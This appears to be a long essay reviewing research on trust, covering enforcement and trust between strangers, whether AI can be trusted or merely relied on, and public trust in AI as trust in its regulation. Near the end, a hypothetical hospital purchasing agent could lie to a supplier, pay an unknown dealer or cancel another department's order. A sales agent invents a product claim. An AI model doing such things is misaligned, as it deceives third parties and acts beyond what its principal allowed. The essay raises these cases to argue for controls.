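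A partner who keeps a promise that nobody can enforce shows something about himself. Magee, in *Doing Away with Lawyers*, explains that such promises set norms and let each side infer that the other's motives are pure. Kessler and Leider (2011), in *Norms and Contracting*, let players make simple contracts before four different games. The most effective contract always included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to do what was best for both.

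Because Malhotra and Murnighan's participants kept the same partner, their results don't show how contracts affect trust in strangers. Kuwabara tested this with 101 students, who received ten points in each round and could spend them to hire an agent for up to ten hours. Good work tripled the points a student spent, while bad work returned only half of them and earned the agent more. The agents were really a computer program that always did good work.

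Kuwabara divided the students into four groups. One had no protection. Another had contracts that would fine an agent for bad work, with a 90 percent chance of enforcement. A third dealt with the same agent every time, and the fourth could see and give ratings. After eight rounds he told the students that their market had run out of new agents, and moved them to a market without enforcement for three more rounds. He measured trust by how many hours the students bought.

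| Group | Trust in rounds 1–8 | Trust in rounds 9–11, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Lowest, at about 3 to 4 hours | The baseline |
| Ratings | Higher than with no protection | About 1.6 hours above the baseline |
| Same agent every time | Higher than with ratings | About the same as the baseline |
| Binding contracts | Highest, at almost 10 hours | Well below the baseline |

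The students with contracts might have ended with the least trust only because the unprotected group had seen eight agents do good work without being forced to. Kuwabara therefore also compared their trust with the unprotected group's trust in its first three rounds, when that group had seen very little. The contract group still trusted less, so the contracts had apparently reduced trust in some way beyond keeping the students from learning about the agents.

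The harm could have come from contrast, since an ordinary risk feels worse after a very safe market. Five years later, Kuwabara repeated the experiment at a different university with a 50 percent chance of enforcement, which lowered trust under contracts to about the level under ratings. After enforcement ended, the students who had used ratings still trusted more than those who had used contracts. In a questionnaire a day or two later, they also agreed more strongly with statements such as "most people are basically honest", averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale against 4.1 for the contract group.

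The success of the ratings is harder to explain. If trust grew only from seeing unforced good behaviour, the unprotected group should have ended with the most trust, because it saw the clearest evidence. Kuwabara suggests that ratings leave a moderate risk, small enough for people to take but large enough that they start to see themselves as trusting. This is plausible, but he didn't measure how the students saw themselves.

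Ratings did less for trustworthiness. When 83 students played the agents instead, those who had worked under ratings did more good work afterwards than those who had worked under contracts, but no more than the unprotected agents had done in their first three rounds. Kuwabara suggests that ratings may only keep honesty from falling as much as it does when other kinds of enforcement end.

An earlier experiment had less favourable results for ratings. In 2004, Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck had real people play each other and found that trust merely returned to the baseline when the ratings ended. Their ratings covered only one previous round, and people rarely cooperated more than half the time. Kuwabara suggests that ratings must work well before they can make anyone more trusting. That seems right, but it also means his own results depend partly on agents who never cheated.

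Kuwabara also recruited 475 people with eBay accounts and had some of them decide how much of $5 to send to a stranger, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Those with more positive ratings sent more if he had asked about their ratings just before the game, but otherwise their ratings made no clear difference. An effect that depends on a reminder probably doesn't much change how people treat strangers from day to day.

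### When enforcement and trust help each other

In *When Social Constraints Increase Trust*, Robbins (2016) disputes the claim that contracts and fines crowd out trust. He asked about 2,800 American online workers to rate their trust in an imaginary car mechanic or fellow student on a scale from 0 to 10. A binding contract raised trust in the mechanic by 0.6 points, and rules backed by fines raised it by 0.75. The fines added 1.4 points among people who said their rating depended wholly on the situation, but only 0.3 among those who said it depended wholly on the mechanic.

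These results are compatible with crowding out, because Robbins never took the sanctions away. He shows that people expect better repairs from a mechanic who could be fined, which Yamagishi would call assurance. He also didn't randomly assign people to think about the situation or the mechanic, so their level of trust may have affected how they explained it.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, asked whether trust is worth more or less when enforcement improves. They set up markets of seven employers and ten workers, who traded for 15 rounds. Employers promised a wage and asked for a certain effort, but workers could always do less. To vary employers' trust, the researchers showed some employers examples of earlier workers who had behaved well, and others examples of workers who had behaved badly.

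In the market with the weakest enforcement, employers could break their wage promises and couldn't recognise workers they had hired before. Workers soon stopped believing the promises, and trust made no difference to what people gained from trading. In the next market, employers had to pay the promised wage. Trusting employers offered more and got more effort in return, but too many workers took the money and shirked, so the employers gradually cut their offers.

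In the strongest market, employers could also see how each worker had performed earlier. Trusting employers paid well, learned which workers worked hard in return, and made those workers their best offers. Both sides gained a lot, and most of the advantage lasted until near the end of the game. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they never found these workers. Better enforcement helped a great deal when employers were trusting, but little or not at all when they weren't.

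None of these rules forced the workers to work hard, so a worker's effort was still good evidence of his character. Bartling and colleagues accept that a perfectly enforceable contract would replace trust, which is close to Shapiro's position. Their results count against the broader claim that every institutional safeguard replaces trust.

### Trust in the police and trust in strangers

Most people never sign a contract with the strangers they meet, but they live under police and courts. Spadaro and colleagues examined whether trust in such institutions makes people trust strangers more. They proposed that it does so by making people feel secure. A woman who expects the police to help if someone robs her can feel safer trusting the people around her.

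In surveys of about 180,000 people in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2014, people who trusted parliament, politicians, the police and the legal system more also trusted other people more. Each additional point of trust in institutions, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with about a third of a point more trust in people. But feeling safe when walking alone after dark accounted for only 4 percent of this connection. One question about walking at night is a crude measure of security, but the result gives little support to the idea that security is the main reason for the connection.

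They then ran an experiment with 94 people recruited through an Austrian university. Each read that the police in a partner's country were either skilled and committed or poorly qualified and negligent, and then decided how much money to send to that partner. The description had no clear effect on how much people sent or how trustworthy they considered the partner. Spadaro and colleagues did find an indirect effect. Reading about better police made people feel more secure, and those who felt more secure thought better of the partner and sent more. But people were asked about security only after they had sent the money, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest direct effect.

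Spadaro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bo Rothstein and Daniel Eek that had a clearer result. Students in Sweden and Romania read about encounters with officials in an imaginary country, some of which involved a bribe. When the officials were corrupt, the students thought ordinary citizens there were less trustworthy too. Rothstein and Eek suggested that people treat officials' conduct as a sign of how everyone in their society behaves. If they are right, corrupt officials can damage trust between people who have never dealt with those officials.

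### From games to courts and business

The games differ from ordinary life in ways that probably exaggerate crowding out. In Kuwabara's experiments, enforcement ended abruptly after a few days, whereas courts rarely disappear so suddenly. His contracts also covered the only thing an agent could do wrong. The roofer's contract covers leaks, but the homeowner can still judge his character by whether he arrives on time, protects her garden and admits to breaking a tile.

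Research on real businesses is divided. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, observes that firms often use contracts and personal relationships together, and that scholars disagree about how each affects the other. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports a survey in which senior managers' answers suggested that contracts help generate trust. But a survey like this can't settle the question, because managers who already trust a supplier may also find it easier to agree on a detailed contract. Imbert, in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, still considers the effects uncertain, and notes that recent research looks at what contracts contain as well as whether firms have them.

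La Porta and colleagues found that countries with better courts tend to have more trust between strangers, although they couldn't show which caused which. If crowding out were strong at the scale of a whole country, those countries should have less. One likely reason for the pattern is that the law leaves most daily conduct alone. People return lost wallets and give honest directions when no one would punish them for doing otherwise, so their neighbours have plenty of chances to see how they behave without enforcement.

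The evidence best supports enforcement that limits how much people can lose by trusting someone, or that records how the people they trust have behaved, while leaving those people some freedom to behave badly. Near-certain penalties are more likely to replace trust in strangers, but this does little harm while the penalties last. It would matter most if a country's courts suddenly stopped working, because people would then have to deal with business partners whose honesty they had never seen tested.

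## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

A homeowner whose ladder breaks is annoyed, but if her roofer finds a rotten beam and covers it up, she feels wronged. Many philosophers explain the difference by saying that she trusted the roofer but merely relied on the ladder. Some of them add that AI is like the ladder, so people who talk of trusting it are making a mistake. This objection may not defeat a theory of system trust in AI, because theorists of system trust also wrote about trust in money, which doesn't require expecting goodwill from money.

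### The case for mere reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance, arguing that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill towards you. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours depended only on his habits. He took his walk so punctually that they could use him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have accused him of betrayal.

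In Russell Hardin's account, known as *encapsulated interest*, the roofer's wish to keep the homeowner as a customer gives him a reason to consider her interests, so trust does not require goodwill. Other philosophers base trust on obligation and say that the homeowner trusts the roofer if she thinks he ought to do good work and will do it for that reason.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies accounts of this sort to AI. A passenger can feel confident in a self-driving car, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does, and Ryan accepts that these are all part of trust. But he thinks trust also requires that the trustee could betray her and that it acts from goodwill or obligation. The car feels nothing for her and nobody can hold it responsible, so he thinks she can only rely on it.

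Ryan considers a looser account, on which trust is just a rational prediction of what someone will do. AI could be trusted in this sense, but so could a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, an example Ryan takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter. The women can predict his conduct and plan around it, yet it would be odd to say that they trust him.

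The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches the same conclusion from a different definition. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises. She argues that AI does not make promises because it is a set of techniques for building software. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted the technology itself, as well as its makers, to be trustworthy. He also feared that calling the technology trustworthy would let its makers avoid responsibility for what they build.

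### How well the premises hold

Whether trust needs a particular motive is partly a choice of words, because ordinary speech allows both views. eCampusOntario's *The Elephant in the Room*, a textbook chapter, points out that people trust their dogs and horses, and that citizens trust governments that don't know them as individuals. A trustee doesn't need to know that anyone trusts it. But Ryan thinks that a man whose dog tears up the couch can only be disappointed.

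A better reason to care about motives is that they help people predict conduct in new situations. If the law against discrimination were repealed, Potter's employer would probably change his behaviour, while a fair-minded employer would not. This matters to anyone who depends on an AI system in untested circumstances, whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance.

Bryson's requirement that trust be between peers seems too strong, since children trust their parents and patients trust surgeons. Her description of AI as a set of techniques fits the field as a whole better than it fits a particular agent that can use someone's bank card.

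The premise that AI has no suitable motive has to be assessed separately for each account of trust. On the goodwill account, Ryan argues that a system that cannot feel anything cannot care about the person who depends on it. This is plausible, but he limited his argument to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and many of today's agents are much more general. He also says that artificial agents act on criteria their designers put in. This description fits a trained model less well, because its developers don't write a rule for each case. A model might check a sum more carefully when the user says that her job depends on it, which would at least be a response to her reliance. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, warn against reading too much into such a response. They distinguish a machine's response to what someone does from a person's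 interpretation of it as a sign of obligation.

Obligation is a harder test for AI. It makes sense for the homeowner to demand an explanation from her roofer because he can recognise that he owed her something and put it right at his own expense. A model can write a gracious apology, but it gives up nothing by doing so.

Encapsulated interest may be the easiest account of trust for an AI system to satisfy, if it makes sense to speak of an AI system's interests at all. The seller's agent in the camera purchase pursues a sale and loses nothing if the buyer never comes back. A developer could train an agent to value repeat business, which would give it something like the roofer's reason to treat her well. At present, the seller or his company has an interest in her return more often than the agent does.

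Feeling betrayed by a machine doesn't show whether it can be trusted or only relied on. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light while his wife urgently needs a hospital. He would feel let down, but he conceded that it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice. People do treat machines socially. In experiments by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, which eCampusOntario describes, people rated a computer more favourably when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used another one, as if to spare its feelings. But people can trust something they shouldn't, so the fact that they already trust technology doesn't support eCampusOntario's conclusion that it no longer matters whether they should.

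People also treat AI systems only partly as social partners. Yasseri and colleagues report that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, and feel less guilty about exploiting it. In one experiment, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage once participants learned they were bots. People evidently respond to a machine's behaviour without feeling that they owe it much.

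### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defends the idea that people can trust AI, without claiming that AI has motives. It borrows the concept of *contractual trust* from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. A person trusts a model in this sense if she believes it can fulfil a particular contract and accepts that she will be worse off if it doesn't. The contract can be any expectation, such as that the model will not discriminate by race, and the model is trustworthy for that contract if it can fulfil it.

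They insist that people state the contract explicitly, and a credit-scoring example shows why. Suppose a model judged 1,000 past loan applications and got only 500 right, no better than a coin flip, but it was right about 450 of the 500 salaried applicants and only 50 of the 500 self-employed ones. A loan officer who knew only the overall score would reject the model, while one who knew the breakdown would have good reason to trust it on salaried applicants.

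Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model *warranted* if the model's capability causes it. To test this, researchers could measure how much doctors trust a diagnostic model, secretly make the model worse, and measure again. If the doctors rate their trust at 8 out of 10 both times, their trust must come from something else, perhaps a polished screen. It would be unwarranted even if the original model was excellent and never harmed anyone. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that a person's belief that an AI will keep its contract may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the AI is.

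*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the idea into a score, which is the user's estimate of how likely the model is to succeed on a given contract, based on evidence of its behaviour. This is close to Coleman's p, the chance that a trustee is honest, except that the score does not include honesty.

Ryan could accept almost all of this and call it reliance. Jacovi and colleagues agree with him that AI has no real intent. They prefer the word "trust" because people attribute intent to AI, which is a weak reason, since attributing intent to a thing doesn't make it a trustee. "Contract" is also too strong a word for an expectation that the model never agreed to. They say that a contract implies an obligation, but the obligation falls on the developer.

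A more serious problem is that someone has to know what to put in the contract. Jacovi and colleagues assume that an AI system's capabilities are well defined. This is reasonable for a credit scorer, but much less so for systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses. The paper notes that some surprising behaviours remain unknown until somebody tries a new kind of input. The roofer's contract had the same gap, because nobody had thought of the rotten beam.

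### Roles, and the people behind the system

People usually fill such gaps with expectations about roles. A patient expects her doctor not to choose a drug because its maker paid him, even if no contract forbids it. Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, suggest that an AI assistant for medical advice may inspire similar expectations. Its user may trust both its competence and its commitment to her health. They call trust in that commitment *alignment trust*, which users can place in the assistant, its developers or both.

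A patient can judge a medical assistant by the standard of its role, but the role doesn't show that the assistant meets that standard. Gabriel and colleagues describe a medical assistant trained on an online forum where people without medical expertise discuss their symptoms. It could sound like a doctor and still give dangerous advice. They also imagine a user who thinks her assistant books holidays to suit her, when its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Doctors have long-standing professional norms and share their patients' goal of health, while developers also have commercial goals. The patient's expectation is therefore sound only if some person or company has taken on the duty that the role suggests.

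Trust in AI may really be trust in the people who make and run it. Ryan does not object to trusting those people. In his view, eBay's users trust the company to deal with cheats but only rely on its website and algorithms. Jacovi and colleagues likewise say that when users trust a model because they trust its developer, this is trust between people, by proxy. Gabriel and colleagues add that users can seldom judge individual developers, so they have to trust the organisation.

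This works well when the organisation knows what its product will do. But a careful and well-meaning developer can still build a sales agent that invents a claim about a camera's shutter. A buyer who believes the claim because they think highly of the developer would be misled, even if their opinion of the developer is correct. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, reviewed the literature and found that trust in AI is not simply a proxy for trust in its developers, though each affects the other. Trust in a developer mostly concerns the care it takes, which is only indirect evidence about any particular thing its agent does.

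### Whether system trust needs goodwill

Shopkeepers don't think that a $20 note cares about them, and few airline passengers wonder whether air traffic control does. Luhmann held that trust in money rests on its functioning, so Ryan's objection seems not to affect system trust. If Ryan insisted that this too is only reliance, then the whole theory of system trust would have been about reliance from the start, and the objection would count no more against AI than against money.

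That reply is correct about the passenger's attitude, but it leaves out how the system works. Some people who work in air traffic control will speak up about something odd on the screen even if no procedure tells them to. Sztompka thought that trust in a system is ultimately trust in such people. Even if that is too strong, a system may depend on goodwill and a sense of duty that its users never think about. If AI replaced those people, the passenger might feel the same, but one of the reasons for her safety would be gone.

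The reply is strongest for an aircraft autopilot. In normal flight it holds the height, heading or route that the pilots have selected. Engineers can specify what it should do at each setting and test whether it does. It decides so little that it needs no goodwill, and the pilots can switch it off. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The victims' families blamed the airline and the manufacturer, and it would have been strange to accuse the autopilot of betrayal. An autopilot, like the wings, is part of the system that passengers trust.

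### A triage tool in a hospital

Suppose an emergency department uses software to rank patients by urgency, and a nurse can change the ranking. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* argues that such systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that fears about their effect on relationships of trust in medicine have some merit. A defender of system trust would answer that the patient trusts the hospital and may never hear of the software.

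That answer holds only while the nurses keep using their own judgment. If the tool ranks 50 of every 1,000 seriously ill patients too low, nurses who look at each patient themselves might catch 40 of these mistakes, because one man has turned grey and another's daughter says he doesn't normally complain. The other ten patients wait too long. After a year of mostly good rankings, the nurses may defer to the tool too much, which researchers call *automation bias*. If they check less carefully and catch only ten mistakes, 40 patients wait too long, four times as many as before, even though neither the software nor the patients' trust has changed.

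The patients can do little about this. Knowles and colleagues distinguish the users of an AI system from its subjects, who are affected by it but generally cannot stop using it. Here the nurse is a user and the patients are subjects. They benefited from the nurse's concern without having to know about it, and Ryan says AI lacks this sort of motive.

The hospital can still protect the patient. The tool produces only a ranking, so the hospital can compare its rankings with what later happened to patients, and can require nurses to record their own judgment before they see the tool's ranking. The tool can therefore remain part of the system the patient trusts, but the hospital has to replace or preserve something the nurses used to provide without being asked.

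### An agent that chooses its own means

A hospital pharmacist needs 500 doses of a scarce drug by Friday. She gives an AI agent a budget of $40,000, an email account and the power to make payments. The agent could order from the usual wholesaler. It could also pay an unknown dealer in advance, falsely tell a supplier that patients will die tonight, or cancel another department's order to free up stock. She didn't forbid the last three because she didn't think of them, but any of them might get the doses.

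A description of the autopilot's function covers nearly everything that passengers need from it. The pharmacist needs the doses, but she also needs the agent to refrain from things she would object to if she knew about them. With a human buyer, she would depend on his sense of what a decent employee does, and his motives would help her predict his conduct. The agent may have learned similar restraint in training, but she would need evidence of that. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that delegating to machines can make dishonesty easier, because an artificial agent may carry out instructions that a human would refuse. They also cite work in which delegation encouraged people to behave better under some conditions.

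A machine that chooses its actions can still count as part of the system if someone can specify the acceptable actions and check that the machine keeps to them. Trading programs decide when to buy and sell shares, and most people would count them as part of the financial system. If the pharmacist lets the agent order only from three approved wholesalers at listed prices, the agent still makes choices, but it is rather like the autopilot. The same model with unrestricted use of an email account is not, so how an agent should be classified depends on its permissions as well as on the model inside it.

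With wide permissions, the agent is in much the same position as the brokers and surgeons Shapiro wrote about, who need discretion to be useful and therefore also need guardians. The patient upstairs may go on trusting the hospital without thinking about the agent, but she is right to do so only if the hospital controls the agent in a comparable way. The supplier who reads the agent's email is in a weaker position, because her trust in medicine gives her little reason to believe that patients will die tonight.

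Even if Baier, Hardin and Ryan are all right about trust, the hospital must still decide whether an agent that selects its own actions is part of the abstract system, which people can take for granted, or a trustee that the abstract system must control. If the agent lacks goodwill, that is a reason for more control, because the hospital can't count on the agent's conscience in situations the rules don't cover.

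## Public trust in AI as trust in its regulation

The woman who applied for the flat never chose the software that scored her, and she may not know it exists. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people are in roughly the same position with AI. In their view, the public trusts or distrusts the rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them, rather than particular AI systems, and people are wary of AI because those rules and bodies are weak. If they are right, a government that wants people to trust AI should hire inspectors before it pays to teach people how AI works.

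### People who did not choose AI

Most research on trust in AI is about users, such as a radiologist who judges a tool and decides whether to rely on it. Knowles and Richards discuss one such model, by Ehsan Toreini and colleagues, which borrows from a theory of trust between people who work together. In this model, the truster forms a belief about the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk, and acts. She then revises her belief based on what happens.

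The applicant can't complete any of these steps. She knows too little about the software to judge its ability, she can't weigh a risk she hasn't heard of, and the landlord acts instead of her. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public is subject to AI rather than using it, so public distrust puts no pressure on the companies that make AI.

This premise was stronger in 2021 than it is now. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 66 percent said they intentionally used AI at least every few months. Most people are therefore users of some AI systems and subjects of others. But asking a chatbot for recipes gives someone no more say over the software that sorts her job application, and she may not know that the employer uses any. About half of the respondents felt they didn't understand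 AI or when and how it was used, according to Melbourne Business School's summary of the survey, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

### Too many systems to assess

Knowles and Richards think that judging AI systems one by one is hopeless as a basis for public trust, because it would take too much work. Suppose an expert needs two weeks to assess one system properly, and 50 systems affect a person in a year. Assessing them all would take 100 weeks of expert work every year, and the expert would have to start again whenever a company updated its software. Choung, David and Seberger (2023), in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, add a moral objection. They favour better public education about AI, but consider it unrealistic and unfair to rely on citizens alone, and think that doing so for long might amount to negligence.

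Knowles and Richards infer that the public can relate to AI only as an abstraction, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". The term refers to the arrangement that sets rules for the companies that build or use AI and provides the means to enforce them, not to the companies themselves. People who trust this arrangement expect it to make companies build decent systems and use them responsibly. This is system trust, and a company's failure can reduce it. If a newspaper reveals that one landlord's software rejects people unfairly, readers may blame the regulators who allowed it as well as the firm that sold it.

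The inference doesn't quite follow. If nobody can assess each system, people need a substitute, but regulation is only one option. A person choosing a chatbot can go by the company's reputation or a friend's experience. The applicant for the flat can't do either, because she doesn't know which company scored her. The argument is therefore more convincing for people who are subject to AI decisions than for those who choose to use it.

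### Shared meanings, norms and power

Knowles and Richards borrow their account of what holds an institution together from Giddens, who wrote of *signification* (shared meanings), *legitimation* (norms) and *domination* (the power to enforce them). In a hospital, a white coat means "doctor" to everyone. One norm is that doctors put a patient's health before profit, and patients can see that the profession takes this seriously when it punishes a doctor who doesn't. The power includes control over things, such as drugs and money, and authority over people, such as a medical board's authority to strike a doctor off.

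People trust the institution more when these parts fit together. If anyone could wear a white coat, or if the board never struck off a doctor, patients would have reason to doubt the rest. Knowles and Richards add that people trust an institution more when it limits its own powerful members than when it relies only on their good character.

When they applied this to AI, they found all of it underdeveloped. Companies and governments had published many statements of ethical principles, but few explained how to put them into practice. Researchers were designing documents to record a system's training data, tests and intended uses, but experts still disagreed about what "fair" meant. Laws against discrimination already covered AI in principle, but they were hard to enforce. For example, the flat-scoring software might reject people because of their postcode, which in some cities is a good guide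 to their ethnicity, but applicants who never learn why they were rejected will not sue.

Knowles and Richards first propose better records, written for inspectors. Some researchers compare AI documentation to the nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could interpret it. A trained inspector with legal powers could, and the public would rely on her approval. They also propose an equivalent of case law, a collection of past decisions about which systems were trustworthy. An inspector judging a new scoring program could then look up the most similar earlier case, and two inspectors would be less likely to reach opposite conclusions.

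### Facework, and why explanations may backfire

A regulator can do excellent work and gain no public trust if nobody hears about it. Giddens described how a doctor's conduct at an access point supports a patient's trust in medicine. Frens Kroeger argued in a 2017 article, on which Knowles and Richards rely, that trust in a representative becomes trust in the system only if people see the representative using the system's own rules and resources. A charming doctor may win trust only for himself. But if he tells his patient that the hospital requires a pharmacist to check every prescription, and she sees the pharmacist do it, she learns about a safeguard that will still protect her when she has a different doctor.

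Knowles and Richards count companies and their employees, lawmakers and regulators among the representatives of AI. The table gives examples of conduct that they think would build or damage trust.

| Structure | Builds trust | Damages trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power to enforce | Pointing to records that outside auditors check | Grand promises about future AI; explaining to the public how models work |
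| Norms | Publicising good systems and the removal of bad ones | Hiding bad systems; companies certifying themselves |
| Shared meanings | Defining "trustworthy" in terms of what worries the public | Giving purely technical reasons for trust |

Although a whole field of research tries to make AI explain itself, Knowles and Richards think that explaining AI to the public suggests that checking it is the citizen's job. If an airline gave passengers a description of the autopilot and invited them to satisfy themselves that it was sound, they might wonder why the engineers hadn't already done so. People don't worry about the chips in their computers, because they assume somebody else has made sure the chips work. Knowles and Richards don't object to explanations for auditors. They also want members of the public to be able to challenge AI systems in court, partly because the judgments would help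 establish norms.

They propose this but did not test it. Its plausibility probably depends on what the explanation covers. A letter describing how the flat-scoring model combines 200 variables is useless to the applicant, but one telling her that she lost points for an unpaid bill, and how to object, lets her challenge the score if she had paid that bill. It shows her a rule that protects her and how to use it, which is facework in Kroeger's sense.

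### A survey of 47 countries

If public trust in AI is trust in its regulation, people's beliefs about regulation should predict their trust in AI better than their understanding of the technology does. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne is large enough to test this well. They questioned representative online panels in each country between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG, the accounting and consulting network, partly funded the research, but the university team ran it independently.

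In a survey of 47 countries, 46 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI systems. Seventy percent thought regulation was necessary, but only 43 percent thought existing laws were sufficient. In every country, people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society. This fits Knowles and Richards's account, in which people doubt whether anyone is controlling AI more than they doubt whether it works.

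Gillespie and colleagues then used four factors to predict how much each person trusted AI. A larger coefficient means that a factor is more strongly associated with trust when the other factors are held constant.

| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Belief in safeguards and confidence in the organisations using AI | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

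Together, these factors explained 79 percent of the variation in trust. The institutional factor was more than five times as strong as literacy, which looks like substantial support for the thesis.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the institutional factor combines two beliefs that Knowles and Richards wanted to keep separate. One is that laws and rules make AI safe. The other is that governments, technology companies, universities and others will develop and use AI in the public's interest. Someone who thinks the law is useless but trusts technology companies to use AI well could get the same score as someone who believes the reverse. Confidence that companies will use AI well is also so close to trust in AI that the model may partly be predicting trust in AI from another measure of the same thing.

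The literacy factor also only partly matches what the thesis requires. It covers how well people felt they understood AI, whether they knew which common technologies used it, how well they thought they could use it, and whether they had any training in it. A person can be good at using a chatbot without knowing how an AI model works. Literacy may also influence trust indirectly. People with training were more likely than those without to expect benefits from AI (89 percent versus 79 percent), and the statistical model counts any trust that comes from those expectations under benefits. People with training were also almost twice as likely to trust AI, so education may increase trust more than the coefficient of 0.11 suggests.

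A single survey also cannot show that belief in regulation causes trust. Among respondents with high incomes, 69 percent thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28 percent of those with low incomes. The high earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI. Both answers may simply reflect contentment with how things are going for them. TUN's *Feeling Connected Boosts Trust in AI, Global Study Finds* reports that researchers at Tampere University in Finland found the most consistent predictors of trust to be a positive attitude to AI and a sense of relatedness when using technology. Someone who already likes AI might both trust it and assume that the rules are adequate.

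The differences between countries raise another doubt, because trust evidently followed what people believed about regulation, which need not match what regulators did. Compared with 39 percent of people in advanced economies, 57 percent in emerging economies trusted AI, and people there were also more likely to think the safeguards adequate. But Egypt and Nigeria, two of the countries with high trust, probably did not supervise AI more strictly than most of Western Europe. The European Union had passed its AI Act by then, though the Act's duties did not yet apply.

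Experience with AI may matter too. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent, while average trust in AI at work fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people came across errors and adjusted their expectations. If so, users judge AI partly by its performance, as Coleman thought people judge any trustee when they can see the results. But in nine of those countries, employees also came to think less of how their employers supported and governed AI, which could also explain the decline.

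### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Comparing two AI systems can separate some of these explanations, because a generally trusting person should trust both. Between February and April 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used at least one Chinese AI product and one foreign one. Respondents rated the Chinese system DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT on five-point scales. The questions covered *cognitive trust*, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and *affective trust*, an emotional attachment that includes willingness to share one's feelings with it. Respondents also rated their trust in the government.

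On average, they trusted DeepSeek slightly more for its competence (3.58 to 3.50) and clearly more on the emotional questions (3.44 to 3.18). The next table shows how these ratings varied with trust in the government, where "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Rating | Low trust in government | High trust in government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cognitive trust | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
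| ChatGPT, cognitive trust | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek, affective trust | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT, affective trust | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

In China, people who trusted the government more also trusted ChatGPT more, even though the government doesn't vouch for it. China restricts access to ChatGPT, and people there reach it through virtual private networks and similar workarounds. A general tendency to trust, or just to agree with statements in questionnaires, would explain this correlation much better than regulation would.

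But that tendency should raise both systems' ratings by about the same amount, and DeepSeek's rose by 0.21 points more on cognitive trust and 0.34 more on affective trust. Something connected with the government helped DeepSeek in particular. It could be regulation, as the thesis requires, or patriotism. Only some of the questions about the government concerned its AI policy. Others asked whether the Communist Party and the government had prestige among ordinary people and cared about their interests. Someone proud of their country might well answer yes to those questions and also prefer a Chinese product.

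Huang and colleagues also suggest that people who trust the government see the limits on what DeepSeek will discuss as protection, but this is a guess, because they didn't ask about those limits. Many of the respondents were students, and people who take the trouble to use ChatGPT from China may be unusual in other ways. To measure affective trust, the researchers asked, among other questions, whether a temporary suspension of the service would upset the user, which measures dependence at least as much as trust. The study also didn't compare trust in the government with technical understanding as explanations for users' trust, so it tests only part of the prediction.

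### Farmers who do not think about regulation

A more basic weakness of questionnaires is that people will usually give an answer when asked whether the laws on AI are adequate, even if they have never thought about it. Attoungbre and Fritzsche (2025) avoided this problem in *System trust and AI between second nature and traditional society* by repeatedly meeting small-scale farmers in Morocco, recording the encounters and analysing the farmers' stories.

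They found that system trust developed around AI devices, but that people saw the technology behind the devices as a kind of second nature to which society is exposed, rather than as something for institutions to develop. A farmer might, for instance, come to rely on a device that tells him when to water, but think of the AI inside it much as he thinks of the weather, so that it wouldn't occur to him to ask who regulates it.

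If this is common, people can have system trust in AI without any opinion about its regulation, which Knowles and Richards did not expect. They could answer that such farmers, who see no alternative, have at most what Luhmann called confidence. That is a fair description, but it means the thesis no longer covers people who have little choice about AI, as it was supposed to. The study describes one setting in depth and can't show how many people elsewhere think this way. Attoungbre and Fritzsche expect trust in AI to raise different difficulties in other places.

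### What an experiment would have to change

An experiment could control for people's general tendency to trust by randomly assigning them to read about different rules. Suppose 2,000 people read about the flat-scoring software. Half of them also read that a public inspectorate tests such programs and can ban them, and half of each group receive a page on how the model works. On Knowles and Richards's account, reading about the inspectorate should raise trust a good deal, while the page on the model should leave it unchanged or lower it. Any drop should be smaller among people who have read about the inspectorate, because they know that someone else is checking.

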